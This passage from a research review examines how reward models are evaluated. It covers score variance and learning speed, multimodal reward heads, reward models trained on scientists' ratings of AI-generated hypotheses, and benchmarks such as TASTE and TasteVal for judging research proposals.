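initial rate of increase in the average score = sum over y of π(y)² (r(y) − m)² ≤ variance of the scores

The inequality holds because a probability is never smaller than its square. When the variance is tiny, learning starts slowly no matter how accurate the ranking is. In the example, the variance is 0.000125 with A and 1.25 with B, which is 10,000 times larger.

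With a KL penalty, A permanently limits how much the policy can improve, rather than only slowing its learning. If β is 0.1, the optimal policy under A would write the best answer only e^0.3, or 1.35, times as often as the worst one. Multiplying all of A's scores by 100 would fix the problem on this prompt, but it would also widen the gap between the best and worst benchmark answers from 3 to 300.

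GRPO avoids part of the problem because it usually divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Both reward models would then give advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and A would be better for training because it assigns them in the right order. But this also magnifies tiny score differences that come only from error.

The spread of scores depends on both the policy and the reward model, so the same reward model can train one policy quickly and another slowly. A benchmark with fixed responses can't detect this. Developers can check the spread with little compute by sampling several answers to each prompt from their own policy and comparing the scores. A wide spread alone isn't enough, since random scores can also have a large variance.

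### Equal scores, different rewards

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, built reward models for text about images. Each is a single linear layer, called a head, applied to the internal activations of a vision-language model whose weights stay fixed. They adapted the earlier idea of training on web continuations by training the head to score a real caption above a copy with an error, such as a red fence described as blue.

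To see how much the choice of errors matters, they trained two heads on 15,000 pairs each. One set contained errors that were easy to detect for CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. The other contained errors that CLIP barely registered. The two heads were about equally accurate on Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3% respectively. On a second benchmark, the head trained on easily detected errors got 72.0% of the hallucination items and 63.4% of the reasoning items right, while the other got 78.4% and 56.8%.

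An overall score can also rank two reward models in the wrong order. On Multimodal RewardBench, the head on a 2-billion-parameter model scored 70.8%, ahead of 65.9% for the head on an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference came from the safety category, where the smaller model's head scored 99.8% and the larger one's 18.7%. Li and colleagues traced these extreme results to response length. On the five categories they considered informative, the larger model's head scored 65.8% and the smaller one's 60.2%.

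The team then used each head to select among 16 responses from a policy, across eight policy-task combinations. Benchmark accuracy did not predict which head would select better responses. This conflicts with the results for *RM-Bench* and *RewardBench 2*, perhaps because those studies compared a wider range of reward models. Among closely related heads, how well the training pairs match the policy's actual mistakes may matter more than general ability.

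Li and colleagues tested that idea by training a head on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own responses, which automatic checks had marked right or wrong. When this head chose the captions, the share mentioning an object missing from the image fell 5.1 percentage points below that of the policy's default captions, whereas the earlier heads had brought no improvement. But the new head scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, the second benchmark, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for the earlier heads.

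The same approach worked for image generation. Using a head trained on checked images to choose outputs raised the share that passed an automatic test by 5.4 percentage points over random choice, though the size of the gain is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 10.3).

The caption result doesn't establish that errors fell in general, because the same check for missing objects supplied the labels and measured the outcome. It also concerns only selection, not training. In one round of DPO, training on verified pairs lowered the policy's hallucination rate from 44.6% to 41.4%, while randomly chosen pairs lowered it to 41.2% and pairs picked by a head trained on edited captions lowered it to 39.0%. Li and colleagues recommend testing a reward model on how well it picks the best of one's own policy's responses. This is sensible for best-of-N but may not show which reward model to train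 with.

### Scientists' opinions of new hypotheses

All these tests need a trustworthy label for which response is better. Nobody knows whether a new scientific hypothesis is right, so the best available label is an expert's opinion. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models propose hypotheses from the puzzles in recent preprints, then asked the preprints' authors to rate them. The team collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

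The team converted each scientist's ratings into preference pairs and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, adding a term for the size of the rating difference. The table shows how often different judges agreed with the scientists on pairs held out from training.

| Judge | Feasibility | Probability of being true | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 50% | 53% | 51% |
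| o4-mini Deep Research, rating each hypothesis separately | 41% | 55% | 43% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing two hypotheses | 59% | 61% | 61% |
| Reward model trained on biologists' ratings | 62% | 67% | 69% |
| Reward model trained on social scientists' ratings | 62% | 67% | 64% |

The Skywork model scored 96.4% on RewardBench but performed close to chance on this test. The language model judges gave almost every hypothesis a fairly good rating, so many of their scores were nearly identical. They did better when they compared two hypotheses directly, but rephrasing the question without changing its meaning changed their choices.

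Bao and colleagues note that their reward models exceed the 61.0% rate at which independent reviewers agreed about conference submissions. The comparison is useful but indirect, because the reviewers were judging whole papers and had not seen these hypotheses. The scientists also knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may have affected their ratings. Most importantly, the reward models predict what experts currently find promising, which may differ from what turns out to be true.

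Experts' tastes also differ. *TIGER* (2026) describes separate reward models for five raters of research ideas, a mix of people and language models. For every rater, the model trained on that rater's own scores made the most accurate predictions. For two of the language model raters, that model beat one trained on another rater's scores by 9.0 and 8.4 percentage points. A single reward model for "good research" would have to average over these differences.

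### Judging proposals for safety research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Getting reliable labels was difficult even with experts. Before discussion, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their pair only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues used only revised judgements in which the researcher had strong confidence. They then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other experts would agree with these labels 77% of the time.

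The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time at maximum effort and 48% at low effort. On 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so Fable 5's maximum-effort result is only narrowly better than chance. Every other model, including Opus 5 and Kimi K3, scored within that range.

Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of the proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same prompt, but there were only 18 such pairs.

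Discussion and the removal of unclear cases raised the human figure to 77%, so an individual researcher might not reach it on ordinary proposals. The models had no comparable discussion.

Models do much better on questions that can be settled by experiment. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them repeatedly design experiments and interpret the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. The score reflects how much computation a model needs to match the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). *TasteVal* measures how well a model investigates a problem that someone has already chosen. *TASTE* also covers whether the problem is worth choosing, and the only labels for that so far are experts' opinions.
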